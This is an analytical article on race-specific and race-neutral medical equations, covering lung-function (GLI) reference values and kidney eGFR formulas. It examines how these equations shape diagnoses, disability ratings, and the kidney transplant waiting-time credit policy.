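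The 2012 equations, which use race as a predictor, come from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group that collected results from 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no tobacco use or respiratory symptoms. GLI Global, published in 2022, uses the same data and statistical method but leaves out race, as Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, list 57,395 White people in the sample and only 3,545 Black people, so simply refitting the equations without race would have mostly reflected White people's lung function. The developers weighted the data so that each racial and ethnic group counts equally, which gives a Black participant about 16 times the weight of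 a White one.

### One breath, two labels

*Towards a Race-Neutral System of Pulmonary Function Test Results Interpretation* (Baugh, Adegunsoye and colleagues, 2023) follows several hypothetical Black men through decisions that depend on spirometry. One is a 50-year-old firefighter, 165 cm tall, with a lingering cough and an FEV1 of 2.26 litres. The expected values and limits in the table are approximations calculated from the published percentages and z-scores.

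| | Race-specific 2012 equation | GLI Global |
|---|---|---|
| Expected FEV1 | 2.83 litres | 3.10 litres |
| His result as a share of that | 80% | 73% |
| z-score | −1.37 | −1.79 |
| Lower limit of normal | 2.15 litres | 2.33 litres |
| Label | Normal | Impaired |

His FVC and his ratio are normal under both equations, so the new label depends entirely on FEV1. In the story, further tests reveal sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and he improves with treatment. Baugh and colleagues chose that ending, and could equally have written one in which a healthy man has an unnecessary bronchoscopy.

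Real patients' scores shift by similar amounts. Moffett and colleagues recalculated the results of 8,431 patients at one medical centre and found that GLI Global lowered Black patients' FEV1 z-scores by an average of 0.43 and raised White patients' by 0.38. If healthy people's scores shift by the same amounts, about 11% of healthy Black people and 2% of healthy White people now fall below the limit for FEV1, compared with 5% of each group under the 2012 equations.

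### Why a count of diagnoses settles nothing

In the same 8,431 patients, the switch raised the share of Black patients with restriction from 26.8% to 37.5% and lowered the share of White patients with it from 22.6% to 18.0%. Moffett and colleagues conclude that the old equations may have obscured impairments in Black patients. They may be right, but this can't be established from these counts, because raising a group's expected value produces more diagnoses in that group whether or not anyone in it is ill. Black patients' odds of a new impairment were 15 times White patients' odds, also because of how the developers built the two sets of equations.

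The 2012 equations fail in the opposite direction, because they put 5% of each group's healthy sample below the limit however good or bad the group's lungs are. If air pollution had reduced the lung capacity of everyone in one group by 10% without causing symptoms, they would still qualify as healthy. The group's expected value would therefore fall by 10%, and the equation would still put 5% of them below the limit. A calibration check within the group would show perfect calibration and would not reveal the damage.

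GLI Global reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the polluted group is one of four equally weighted groups, the shared expected value falls by about 2.5%, so most of the group's loss becomes visible. But the expected value also falls for the other three groups, which were not exposed to the pollution.

### Tests against symptoms, scans and deaths

A fair test needs outcomes that spirometry doesn't define. Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, used US national surveys of 14,123 adults from 2007 to 2012 and recorded deaths up to the end of 2015. They applied both the 2012 equation for White people and the one for Black people to every participant, but did not test GLI Global. The White equation classed FEV1 as impaired in 36.9% of Black adults, and the Black equation in 9.3%.

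The other 28% or so had results between the two limits. Compared with people above the White limit, they had a 48% higher rate of breathlessness and an 87% higher death rate (95% interval 42% to 146%). A result in that range is clearly not harmless, but we can't use these differences to decide where the limit belongs, because if risk rises steadily as volume falls, people just below any limit will do worse than people above it.

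Ekström and Mannino also had a more informative finding, that Black and White adults above the White limit had similarly low rates of breathlessness and death. If smaller volumes were simply normal for Black people, Black adults above that limit would have unusually good lungs for their group and might be expected to do better than the White adults above it, though other disadvantages could have cancelled that out. Race-specific equations did not improve prediction either, since the AUC for death was 0.77 with or without them.

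Non and colleagues studied current and former smokers, comparing how well each equation's results explained breathlessness and signs of lung damage on CT scans, such as emphysema. The race-specific equations had no advantage. Adding race did help to predict how much air healthy people who had never smoked could blow out, raising a measure of explained variation from 0.485 to 0.547 in one sample. Both results are correct, but defenders of race-specific equations tend to cite the one from healthy people and critics the one from smokers.

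The evidence from lung-function decline in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The study included 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital who had at least two tests between 1997 and 2020. Under the race-neutral equations, GLI Global, FEV1 changed from normal to abnormal for 110 of the 988 Black patients.

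| Black patients' first FEV1 | Decline in FEV1 per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal under both equations | 1.59% | 0.89% to 2.29% |
| Normal in 2012, abnormal under GLI Global | 2.06% | 0.64% to 3.47% |
| Abnormal under both | 1.89% | 1.19% to 2.58% |

The difference in FEV1 decline between the middle group and the normal group was far from significant (p = 0.56), though the paper describes the middle group's decline as accelerated and suggests that the new label is accurate. Even patients with a clearly abnormal FEV1 declined at nearly the same rate as normal ones, so the rate of decline is little help in judging whether the middle group is labelled correctly. For FVC, the relabelled Black patients declined no faster than the normal group. White patients with an abnormal FVC had the slowest decline of all, possibly because the sickest died or stopped coming for tests.

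The largest comparison, a 2024 analysis of 369,077 people from five datasets, found that the two sets of equations predicted outcomes about equally well. The AUC for death from any cause within ten years was 0.620 with both. GLI Global was slightly better at predicting hospital admission (0.584 against 0.573) and slightly worse at predicting death within 45 days on the lung-transplant waiting list (0.564 against 0.573).

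The similar AUCs are less reassuring than they look, because almost 80% of these people came from UK Biobank, a British research database whose participants in the analysis were 95% White. Changing the equation shifts the scores of people of the same race together and leaves their ranking almost unchanged, so the AUC could hardly have moved. The racially mixed American surveys provide a better test, but the AUC still covers every possible cutoff, whereas a clinic uses one or two. For most of these outcomes, GLI Global at the usual lower limit flagged more of the Black participants who had the outcome and more of those who did not. Among White and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both groups.

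### How far the old label shaped these outcomes

Outcomes other than the diagnosis, such as death, can still depend on it, because a diagnosis leads to treatment. This could even produce the main evidence for using one equation for all races. Suppose race-specific equations are right, and that at a certain lung volume the untreated risk of death is 12% for White patients and 9% for Black patients. Doctors treat only the White patients, whom the old equation labels impaired, and cut their risk by a quarter. The recorded risk is then 9% in both groups, which makes the same volume look equally dangerous for both.

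The strength of this effect varies by study. It is probably weak in the national surveys, which sampled the general population, because most participants had probably never had a breathing test in a clinic. It could be stronger in Boston, where every participant was a patient and treatment may have slowed the decline of those with abnormal results. Medical care seems least able to alter CT evidence of emphysema, although a diagnosis may have persuaded some people to stop smoking.

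Deaths on the transplant waiting list are the outcome most exposed to the equations' own influence. Until recently, a low FVC relative to the expected value raised the priority of patients with restrictive disease. Those patients got lungs sooner and so had less time to die while waiting, which would make a low relative FVC look less dangerous than it was. If transplant centres were mostly using race-specific equations, those equations may have predicted waiting-list deaths better than their AUC of 0.573 suggests.

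### Who would gain and who would lose

The 2024 analysis also projected the effects of switching everyone in the United States from the 2012 equations to GLI Global. Among people aged 6 to 79, 12.5 million would gain or lose a finding of impairment. Medical impairment ratings, which help determine compensation for work-related illness, would change for 8.16 million adults, becoming more severe for 2.68 million and less severe for 5.49 million. The table gives net changes.

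| Projected change | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment without obstruction | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Too impaired to be a firefighter | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe medical impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The researchers applied the equations to a national survey, so most of these people will never take a lung-function test whose result affects them. The firefighting figures cover all working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, though the country has only about a million active firefighters. The disability figures are more concrete. About 216,000 Black veterans would receive more, in some cases over $27,000 a year, while 150,000 White veterans would lose either $1,991 or $4,110 a year.

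The transplant projection is now only of historical interest because current allocation scores don't use spirometry. On the 2020 waiting list, GLI Global would have moved Asian and Black candidates up by 21 places on average, shortening their expected wait by about four days. Hispanic and White candidates would have dropped four places and waited about a day longer. One woman would have moved up 150 places.

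A diagnosis of impairment can help or harm the same person at different ages. Baugh and colleagues' invented patients include three whose lung function stays the same but whose results change under a new equation. A 22-year-old applicant to a fire service goes from 77% to 69% of the expected FEV1, just below the 70% standard, and his job offer goes on hold. A 60-year-old firefighter who can no longer work goes from 84% to 78%, and now meets the 80% threshold for disability. A man with early lung cancer would have 31% of the expected FEV1 after surgery by the old equation but 29% by the new one, which is below the 30% cutoff for operating.

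Both effects have already occurred in the United States. A 1978 federal standard for cotton workers lowered the expected values for Black workers by 15%, with the stated purpose of preventing discrimination in hiring. Khazanchi and colleagues recount that in the 1990s the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning used race-specific criteria to argue that Black workers were not impaired enough to join a lawsuit over lung damage. A Maryland judge rejected the argument in 1999.

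In both cases, the deeper problem is that spirometry is a poor measure of fitness for work. Khazanchi and colleagues report that early validation studies found differences as large as 150% between people's measured exercise capacity and estimates based on their FEV1. Changing the expected value moves people across a threshold that already had little evidence behind it.

### The dispute over the switch

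A 2021 American Thoracic Society workshop on race ended without consensus, partly because participants worried that a change could cause harm. Five new studies followed, and in April 2023 the society recommended that laboratories adopt a race-neutral average, such as GLI Global. Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. They argue that race is a poor guide to an individual's biology, and that treating low lung volumes as normal for a group can conceal the effects of pollution, poverty and racism. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep using race.

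Most, but not all, of the workshop participants agreed. The statement warns that the harms of the change are poorly understood and that doctors should interpret results near the limit cautiously. It also acknowledges that GLI Global is a "race composite", because the developers used race to weight the data.

Overdiagnosis is the most obvious danger. Ekström and Mannino, who favour a common equation, point out that using the White equation for everybody would label almost 40% of Black adults as having reduced lung function. GLI Global would label fewer, but some healthy people would still face scans, procedures and worry. Supporters of the switch reply that missing a disease also does harm, and that doctors should not diagnose disease from spirometry alone. The second reply is good advice for clinics, but it is less help to a job applicant whose employer looks only at the percentage.

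Surgery is a harder case. In a 2023 study, Bonner and colleagues found that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients when they used race-neutral equations to interpret lung-function results. That could deny some patients a cure, or spare others an operation their lungs could not withstand. Baugh and colleagues recommend an exercise test when the result is borderline, and in their example a man passes the test and has the operation. A hospital that switches equations without offering the test would take a real risk with patients whose results are borderline.

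The objection to averaging populations partly concerns White patients. In the letter *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, Wallbanks (2026), a British hospital specialist, argues that pooling several populations widens the normal range and hides early disease. By the estimate from Moffett and colleagues' figures, an average healthy White person now has to lose about 2.0 standard deviations of FEV1 before the result becomes abnormal, up from about 1.6. Wallbanks adds that GLI Global contains no new data. The 2012 equations left out large samples from Oman, Iran and Pakistan because these differed too much from the rest, and Wallbanks asks why mixing different populations has since become acceptable.

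Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, concede that the field has done a poor job of including diverse populations and that all reference equations rest on an outdated idea of health. They cite studies in which race-neutral results matched symptoms, scans and deaths more closely. This is a fair answer to the claim that race-specific equations are more accurate, but it does not address the wider normal range. The Boston study is slightly reassuring because White patients whose FEV1 became normal under GLI Global declined at about the same rate as those who had been normal all along, but the differences between groups were again too small and uncertain to prove much.

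The biological evidence on why lung volumes differ by race is mixed. Ekström and Mannino cite genetic studies in which people with more African ancestry had lower lung volumes even after adjustment for income and exposures. Wallbanks suggests that longer limbs relative to the torso could explain some of the difference. Non and colleagues found that replacing height with other body measurements neither improved the equations nor reduced the racial differences. Even if the difference in volume were fully inherited, only outcomes could show whether a small volume is dangerous.

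Both sides would prefer to rely less on expected values. Wallbanks would test people in their twenties, when their lungs are at their best, and compare later results with that baseline. Bhakta and colleagues want doctors to pay more attention to changes over time, and want researchers to base limits on health outcomes rather than on the lowest 5% of a sample. Either approach would stop the equation from defining the disease. But hardly any 60-year-old patients have a test from their twenties, and limits based on outcomes would need data in which the old label had not influenced treatment.

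Wallbanks also points out that if laboratories no longer need to enter race, many may stop recording it, and later auditors could not then use their records to check how GLI Global performs in each racial group.

### What clinics have measured since

Doctors have changed their minds quickly. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed US lung specialists in early 2024. Of the 66 who replied, 64% recommended race-neutral equations and 9% wanted race-specific ones alone, whereas most clinicians in a 2021 survey had favoured race-specific equations. About half said their laboratory had already switched. Only 29% of those invited replied, and nearly all worked in academic hospitals, so the national share was probably lower. (Equipment and software have also slowed the change.)

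Studies that followed patients after a switch are hard to find. Most published studies recalculate old test results. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the new equations to 7,877 patients' results from 2017 to 2024 at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, where 89% of the patients tested were Black. The share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, and the share with a restrictive pattern rose from 6.1% to 36.6%.

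Most of that second increase has little to do with GLI Global, which covers only spirometry. The hospital was also replacing its equations for total lung capacity. The old equation for men dated from 1964, was based on a supposedly healthy sample that included many smokers, and came with a further 12% reduction for Black patients. The new equation is based entirely on data from White people. A laboratory that adopts the whole GLI package therefore compares Black patients' spirometry with a mixed population and their lung capacity with a White one.

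Military data suggest a much smaller effect in fit young adults. In *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry*, Holley, Oweis and colleagues (2025) recalculated results for US service members. Among the 155 who would have needed testing before deployment under military rules, GLI Global raised the share with abnormal results from 9.8% to 11.6%, or about three more people.

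None of these figures shows whether patients got more treatment, lost jobs or missed operations. The projected disability payments depend on programmes changing their rules. Khazanchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that some programmes run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and other federal agencies still required race-based equations.

About 30% of the VA's laboratories had switched equations when it paused the change. Researchers could therefore compare diagnoses, cancer operations and deaths at those laboratories' hospitals with those at other VA hospitals, before and after the switch.

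## The kidney-function equation: replacement and repayment of lost waiting time

Unlike lung function, kidney function can be checked against an independent standard. A laboratory can measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, and an equation's prediction doesn't affect the result. Auditors can therefore test a kidney equation against these measurements even after doctors have relied on it for 20 years. They can't test it against records of referrals, transplant listings and transplants, because the equation helped to determine all three.

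The US transplant network stores a candidate's estimated kidney function only if it is 20 or lower (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). If the equation gave a patient 21, the registry has no number for that day, just as a clinic with a birth-calculator cutoff has no attempted labours to record among the women it refused.

### Measured and estimated filtration

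The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. One way to measure it is to inject iothalamate, a substance that the kidneys remove, and then take timed samples of urine and blood:

$$\text{GFR}=\frac{U\times V}{P}$$

Here $U$ is the concentration in the urine, $V$ the rate at which urine is produced and $P$ the concentration in the blood plasma. If the urine is ten times as concentrated as the plasma and flows at 2 millilitres a minute, the GFR is 20.

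Measuring GFR directly takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, which builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. This estimate is called eGFR. The first widely used formula, the MDRD equation of 1999, came from 1,628 patients with kidney disease, according to Tufts Medicine. It raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, and its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, raised it by 16%. The developers had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR, and attributed this to greater muscle mass. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call the muscle explanation a misconception. But later studies have also found higher average creatinine in Black people, so the difference could be real even if the explanation is wrong.

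The coefficient mattered most at an eGFR of 20. Adults on the US transplant list start accumulating waiting time when their GFR is 20 or lower or when they begin regular dialysis, whichever comes first. Waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, and the average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### One patient, three formulas

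For a man whose creatinine $C$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, which includes nearly all men with advanced kidney disease, the 2009 and 2021 equations are

$$\text{eGFR}_{2009}=141\left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times0.993^{\,\text{age}}\times1.159\ \text{(if Black)}$$

$$\text{eGFR}_{2021}=142\left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times0.9938^{\,\text{age}}$$

The first comes from QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* and the second from *eGFR Equations for Adults* by NIDDK, the US government's kidney institute. Suppose a 55-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6.

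| Equation | Result if he is Black | Result if he is White |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The two men have the same blood test result, but under either old equation only the White man could start accumulating waiting time. The new equation allows both men to start.

The 2021 equation omits race, and its developers also refitted the other terms of the 2009 equation. For men aged 55, the creatinine level that gives an eGFR of 20 used to be 3.29 for White patients and 3.72 for Black patients. It is now 3.47 for both, so Black patients qualify earlier than before and White patients slightly later.

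### How long was the delay?

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*. They used yearly blood tests from 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease to work out when each person's eGFR would first fall below 20, with and without the 2009 race coefficient. Of the 1,616 who began at 20 or above, 462 fell below 20 with the coefficient and 589 without it. The median time to falling below 20 was 13.9 years with the coefficient and 12.0 years without it, a difference of 1.9 years.

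Dividing by 1.159 turns an eGFR of 23.2 into 20, so someone whose eGFR falls by 1.7 points a year is bound to reach 20 almost two years sooner. We can't tell from this calculation whether the earlier or the later date was right.

Zelnick and colleagues compared estimated with measured GFR in 311 participants whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. The estimates were too high by an average of 3.1 points with the coefficient and too low by 1.7 without it. When the measured GFR was between 20 and 25, the estimates were 5.1 points too high with the coefficient and 1.3 too high without it. Removing the coefficient therefore seemed to make the equation more accurate in the range where transplant decisions are made.

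Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, replied that this result came from how Zelnick and colleagues had selected patients. In an invented example, 100 people have an eGFR of 40, and half of them have a measured GFR of 35 and half 45. Another 100 have an eGFR of 50, and half of them have a measured GFR of 45 and half 55. The equation is perfectly calibrated, since each group's average measurement equals its estimate. But everyone with a measured GFR of 35 has an estimate of 40, so an analyst who looks only at people with low measurements will conclude that the equation overestimates.

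Hsu and colleagues then used data from the same cohort and selected patients in both ways.

| Patients selected | Average error, Black patients | Average error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Measured GFR below 45 | 4.0 too high | 3.2 too high |
| Estimated GFR below 45 | 0.7 too low | 1.1 too low |

The overestimate also appeared in patients who were not Black, whose estimates had no race coefficient. When Hsu and colleagues selected patients by estimated kidney function, the overestimate disappeared in both groups.

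Hsu and colleagues seem to be right about this. A doctor deciding whether to refer someone sees the estimate, not the measurement, so the equation should be checked by whether patients with a given estimate have that GFR on average. In these data, they do under the old equation. The Black patients with an eGFR below 45 had an average measured GFR of 34.2 and an average estimate of 33.5, which deleting the coefficient would have lowered to 28.9.

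Zelnick and colleagues answered a different question, about people whose kidney function is truly low enough for listing. Many of them wait because their estimate is still too high. However, that happens to patients of every race, and in Hsu and colleagues' figures the overestimate was only 0.8 points larger for Black patients.

### Moving the error from one group to another

The old equation did less well elsewhere. In *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, Inker and colleagues (2021) developed the 2021 equation from ten studies with 8,254 participants and tested it on 4,050 people from 12 other studies. All participants had a measured GFR, so this was not naive refitting. The table gives the median error in the validation data.

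| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 refit | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The refit turned an overestimate for Black participants into an underestimate of the same size, and it increased a very small error for everyone else. The gap between the two groups' errors was 3.2 points under the old equation and 7.5 under the new one, about the same as after deleting the coefficient without refitting. Like the race-free heart-risk rule, the new equation gives the same estimate to everyone with the same inputs, so refitting could only change how the error was divided between the groups.

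A task force from the two main US kidney organisations knew this when it recommended the 2021 equation for immediate use. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the task force spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including agreement with measured GFR, consequences for care and whether laboratories could adopt the equation. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* says that removing race introduced a small bias that is acceptable for routine decisions.

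A low estimate of kidney function helps a patient on the transplant list but can harm one taking a drug that the kidneys clear. Suppose doctors halve the dose of such a drug when eGFR is below 30. A 55-year-old Black man with an eGFR of 32 under the 2009 equation has one of about 29 under the new equation, so his dose is halved. If his measured GFR is 33, he now gets too little of the drug, and if it is 27, he was getting too much before. When the dose matters a great deal, it is better to measure his GFR.

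The other objection concerns patients who are not Black. A 65-year-old White man with a 2009 eGFR of 58 gets about 62 from the 2021 equation, which is above the usual cutoff of 60 for moderate kidney disease. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) estimates that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports an estimate that the total number of Americans with kidney disease would fall from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. Both figures are projections, and most people so close to the cutoff have mild disease, so the figures poorly predict how many people will miss a treatment they need.

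Williams also argues that the old equations led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. That fits Hsu and colleagues' data fairly well but not Inker and colleagues', in which the old equation flattered Black patients' kidneys by about three points more than other patients'. Other studies don't settle the matter:

- A 2024 review of US research, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found errors in both directions among Black participants. Equations with a race term tended to overestimate, and in one study the 2009 equation with race deleted was too low by 12.3 points.
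- At a US county hospital with many Black patients, *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* found that the 2021 equation had the least bias in both Black and White patients.
- In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black people than in White people. Deleting the race term from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy in Black people.

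The most likely explanation is that the relation between creatinine and GFR varies among the populations that researchers record as Black, so a coefficient of 1.159 was roughly right in some and too large in others.

### Europe's choice

*CYSTATIN C*, a review, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine instead kept the 2009 equation. It told laboratories not to report the separate value for Black patients, on the grounds that Europe has fewer Black patients. The 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who are not Black, who are the large majority.

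The added error falls entirely on the Black minority. In Inker and colleagues' data, the version that Black Europeans now get had the largest error of any in the table. The English results are more reassuring and probably the better guide for Britain. The American and European bodies both removed race from the calculation, but they arrived at different estimates for the same blood test. Our 55-year-old has an eGFR of 19.1 in Chicago and 17.9 in a European city that follows the federation's advice.

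### Cystatin C

Measuring cystatin C could avoid the choice between the two groups. This protein, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but its level seems to depend much less on whatever makes creatinine differ by race. When developers added it to the older CKD-EPI equation in 2012, the race coefficient shrank from 16% to 8%. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than their creatinine equation, with smaller differences between groups. The English study found no evidence that the accuracy of any equation containing cystatin C differed by ethnicity.

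European and American bodies both recommend wider use of the test. The main obstacles are that it costs more than a creatinine test and fewer laboratories offer it.

Cystatin C results also appear to count against the claim that the race coefficient delayed Black patients. Zelnick and colleagues calculated when their participants would have reached 20 on a cystatin C equation, which had no race term. On that equation, 448 people reached 20, close to the 462 who reached it on creatinine with the race coefficient and far from the 589 who reached it without the coefficient. If the cystatin C data are sound, this suggests that the coefficient gave about the right date. But there may have been a problem with those data, because the paper reports a correlation of only 0.03 between the cystatin C estimate and measured GFR, which is implausibly low for a standard kidney test.

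The old arrangement was still flawed. Even a coefficient that is right on average is wrong for many individuals, and before 2022 a Black patient whose estimate was 20.8 could lose months of waiting time because of it. But the evidence on accuracy makes it hard to say how much of the two-year gap was an error.

### Listings and transplants after the switch

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned equations with a race term from 27 July 2022. Howell compared the year before the ban with the year after.

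| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| Black candidates whose waiting time began with dialysis | 61.4% | 55.4% |
| Black recipients who had a transplant before starting dialysis | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Black patients' share of all kidney transplants | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, Black candidates | 4.99 | 4.42 |
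| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, White candidates | 6.39 | 5.43 |

The figures in the first three rows changed as one would expect if the new equation brought people onto the list earlier. The changes are modest, and Howell gives no matching figures for other groups, so they could be part of a general trend. Deaths fell in every racial and ethnic group, and proportionally more among White candidates than Black candidates, which is a reason not to credit the new equation with the decline.

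Some hospitals switched long before they had to, including Northwestern Medicine in Chicago in November 2021, so the "before" year already contains some race-free estimates. This probably makes the comparison understate the equation's effect on listing. The comparison may overstate the effect on transplants, because a second policy began halfway through the "after" year. Because the figures start only when someone joins the list, they also can't show whether family doctors now refer Black patients to kidney specialists sooner, which should be the first effect of a change in eGFR.

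### Giving back waiting time

Changing the equation did nothing for people who had already lost time. In December 2022, the OPTN's board voted unanimously to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is the organisation that ran the network.) The policy took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave every kidney transplant programme a year to do the following:

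1. Tell all its candidates about the policy.
2. Search for old blood tests that gave a Black candidate an eGFR above 20 with the race term but 20 or below without it.
3. Send the evidence to the OPTN, which moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of the test.
4. Confirm that it has reviewed its whole list.

Programmes must still do this for people who join the list now, since someone delayed in 2019 may only recently have been referred.

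This is a fairly pure form of redress, because the network directly changed what the rule had affected, patients' places in a queue. It did not have to prove what would otherwise have happened to each patient, but that makes the size of the credit somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of race-free equation is one source of arbitrariness. Many old laboratory reports printed one value for Black patients and another for everyone else, and Obayemi and colleagues explain that a programme can use the second value as evidence. That value comes from the 2009 or MDRD equation with race deleted, which in Inker and colleagues' data underestimated Black patients' GFR more than the 2021 refit did. If the 55-year-old's eGFR is falling by two points a year, he would get about ten months of credit by the 2021 equation and about 17 months by the old second value. Seventeen months would put him where a White man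 with the same creatinine would have been at the time, while ten months is closer to equal treatment at the same measured GFR.

The credit also begins on the date of the blood test, even if the patient joined the list years later. Other candidates who are not yet on dialysis get waiting time only from the day they join. Suppose a Black man and a White man both had a creatinine of 3.6 in 2018, neither got a referral, and both joined the list when they started dialysis in 2021. The Black man can now get three years of credit, while the White man gets none. The coefficient may not have caused the Black man's delay, since the White man's eGFR was 17.9 and his doctor didn't refer him either. But the Black man's eGFR of 20.8 may have been why his doctor didn't refer him. No record can show which explanation is right, and the policy grants the credit without proof that the coefficient caused the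 delay.

### What happened to transplant rates

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credit. The median credit was 1.7 years, the middle half were between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the largest was 21.2 years. These figures come from *Wait Time Modifications for Black Transplant Candidates Affected by Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, by Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues, which is described in detail in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The study covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025, 56,344 of them Black, and used an interrupted time series, like the national study of the birth calculator.

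The policy coincided with a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0). Their rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but the rate among other candidates fell equally fast, so the gain relative to them did not shrink.

Two further findings make it more likely that the credit caused the rise. First, the number of transplants from living donors did not change significantly. A living donor usually gives a kidney to a particular person, so waiting time hardly matters, but a general improvement in Black patients' care should have increased these transplants too. Second, Lyden, Miller and colleagues compared Black candidates with non-Black candidates of similar age, health and time on dialysis (*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*) and found that transplants from deceased donors rose only in the Black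 group.

The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests. The policy had a start date, but programmes submitted their requests gradually. Only 6,103 credits had gone through by July 2023, and by then 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that they had finished. The true effect probably built up over that year, so a model with a single jump can only approximate it.

Howell counts 506 credited patients who had received a kidney by July 2023, but some of them would probably have had a transplant by then anyway, so the count doesn't measure the policy's benefit. Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between Black and non-Black candidates in deaths on the waiting list after the policy. That comparison would miss much of any benefit, because people who get a kidney leave the list and their later survival isn't included.

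### Did anyone lose a kidney?

The study found no significant change among candidates who were not Black. HCPLive prints the estimate as a rise of 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.7. The middle of that interval is about −0.6, so the estimate is probably a small fall printed without its minus sign.

This does not prove that nobody lost out under the policy, because backdating changes the order of the queue without adding kidneys. If the supply is fixed, each extra kidney for a Black candidate is one fewer for someone else, whether or not a study can detect the loss.

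A loss among other candidates would be hard to detect here because it would be spread over more people. There were 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If all 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 Black listings had come from them, their rate would have fallen by 2.4 per 1,000, which is outside the interval. But the 5.3 is also uncertain. If the true gain was 3.5, the matching loss would be 1.6, just inside the interval. The results therefore don't rule out that all the extra kidneys came from other candidates, though a partial transfer fits better.

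A growing supply could also have hidden the transfer. Kidney transplants of all kinds rose from 24,435 in the year ending July 2022 to 26,835 the following year. Non-Black patients had 1,451 more transplants than before, but they might have had even more without the credit. A patient whose transplant is delayed from March to June is worse off, even in a year when the group's total rises.

That loss is not necessarily unfair. If the old equation wrongly held some patients back, others moved ahead of them because of the error, and the credit restores the order the list should have had. This argument is persuasive for a patient who would have joined the list on the day of the blood test. It is weaker when the credit covers years in which nobody would have referred the patient anyway, and weaker still if Hsu and colleagues are right that the old estimates were accurate.

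### People who got nothing back

At Northwestern Medicine, Obayemi and colleagues followed up all 274 Black candidates whom UNOS had identified for review.

| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying blood test found | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

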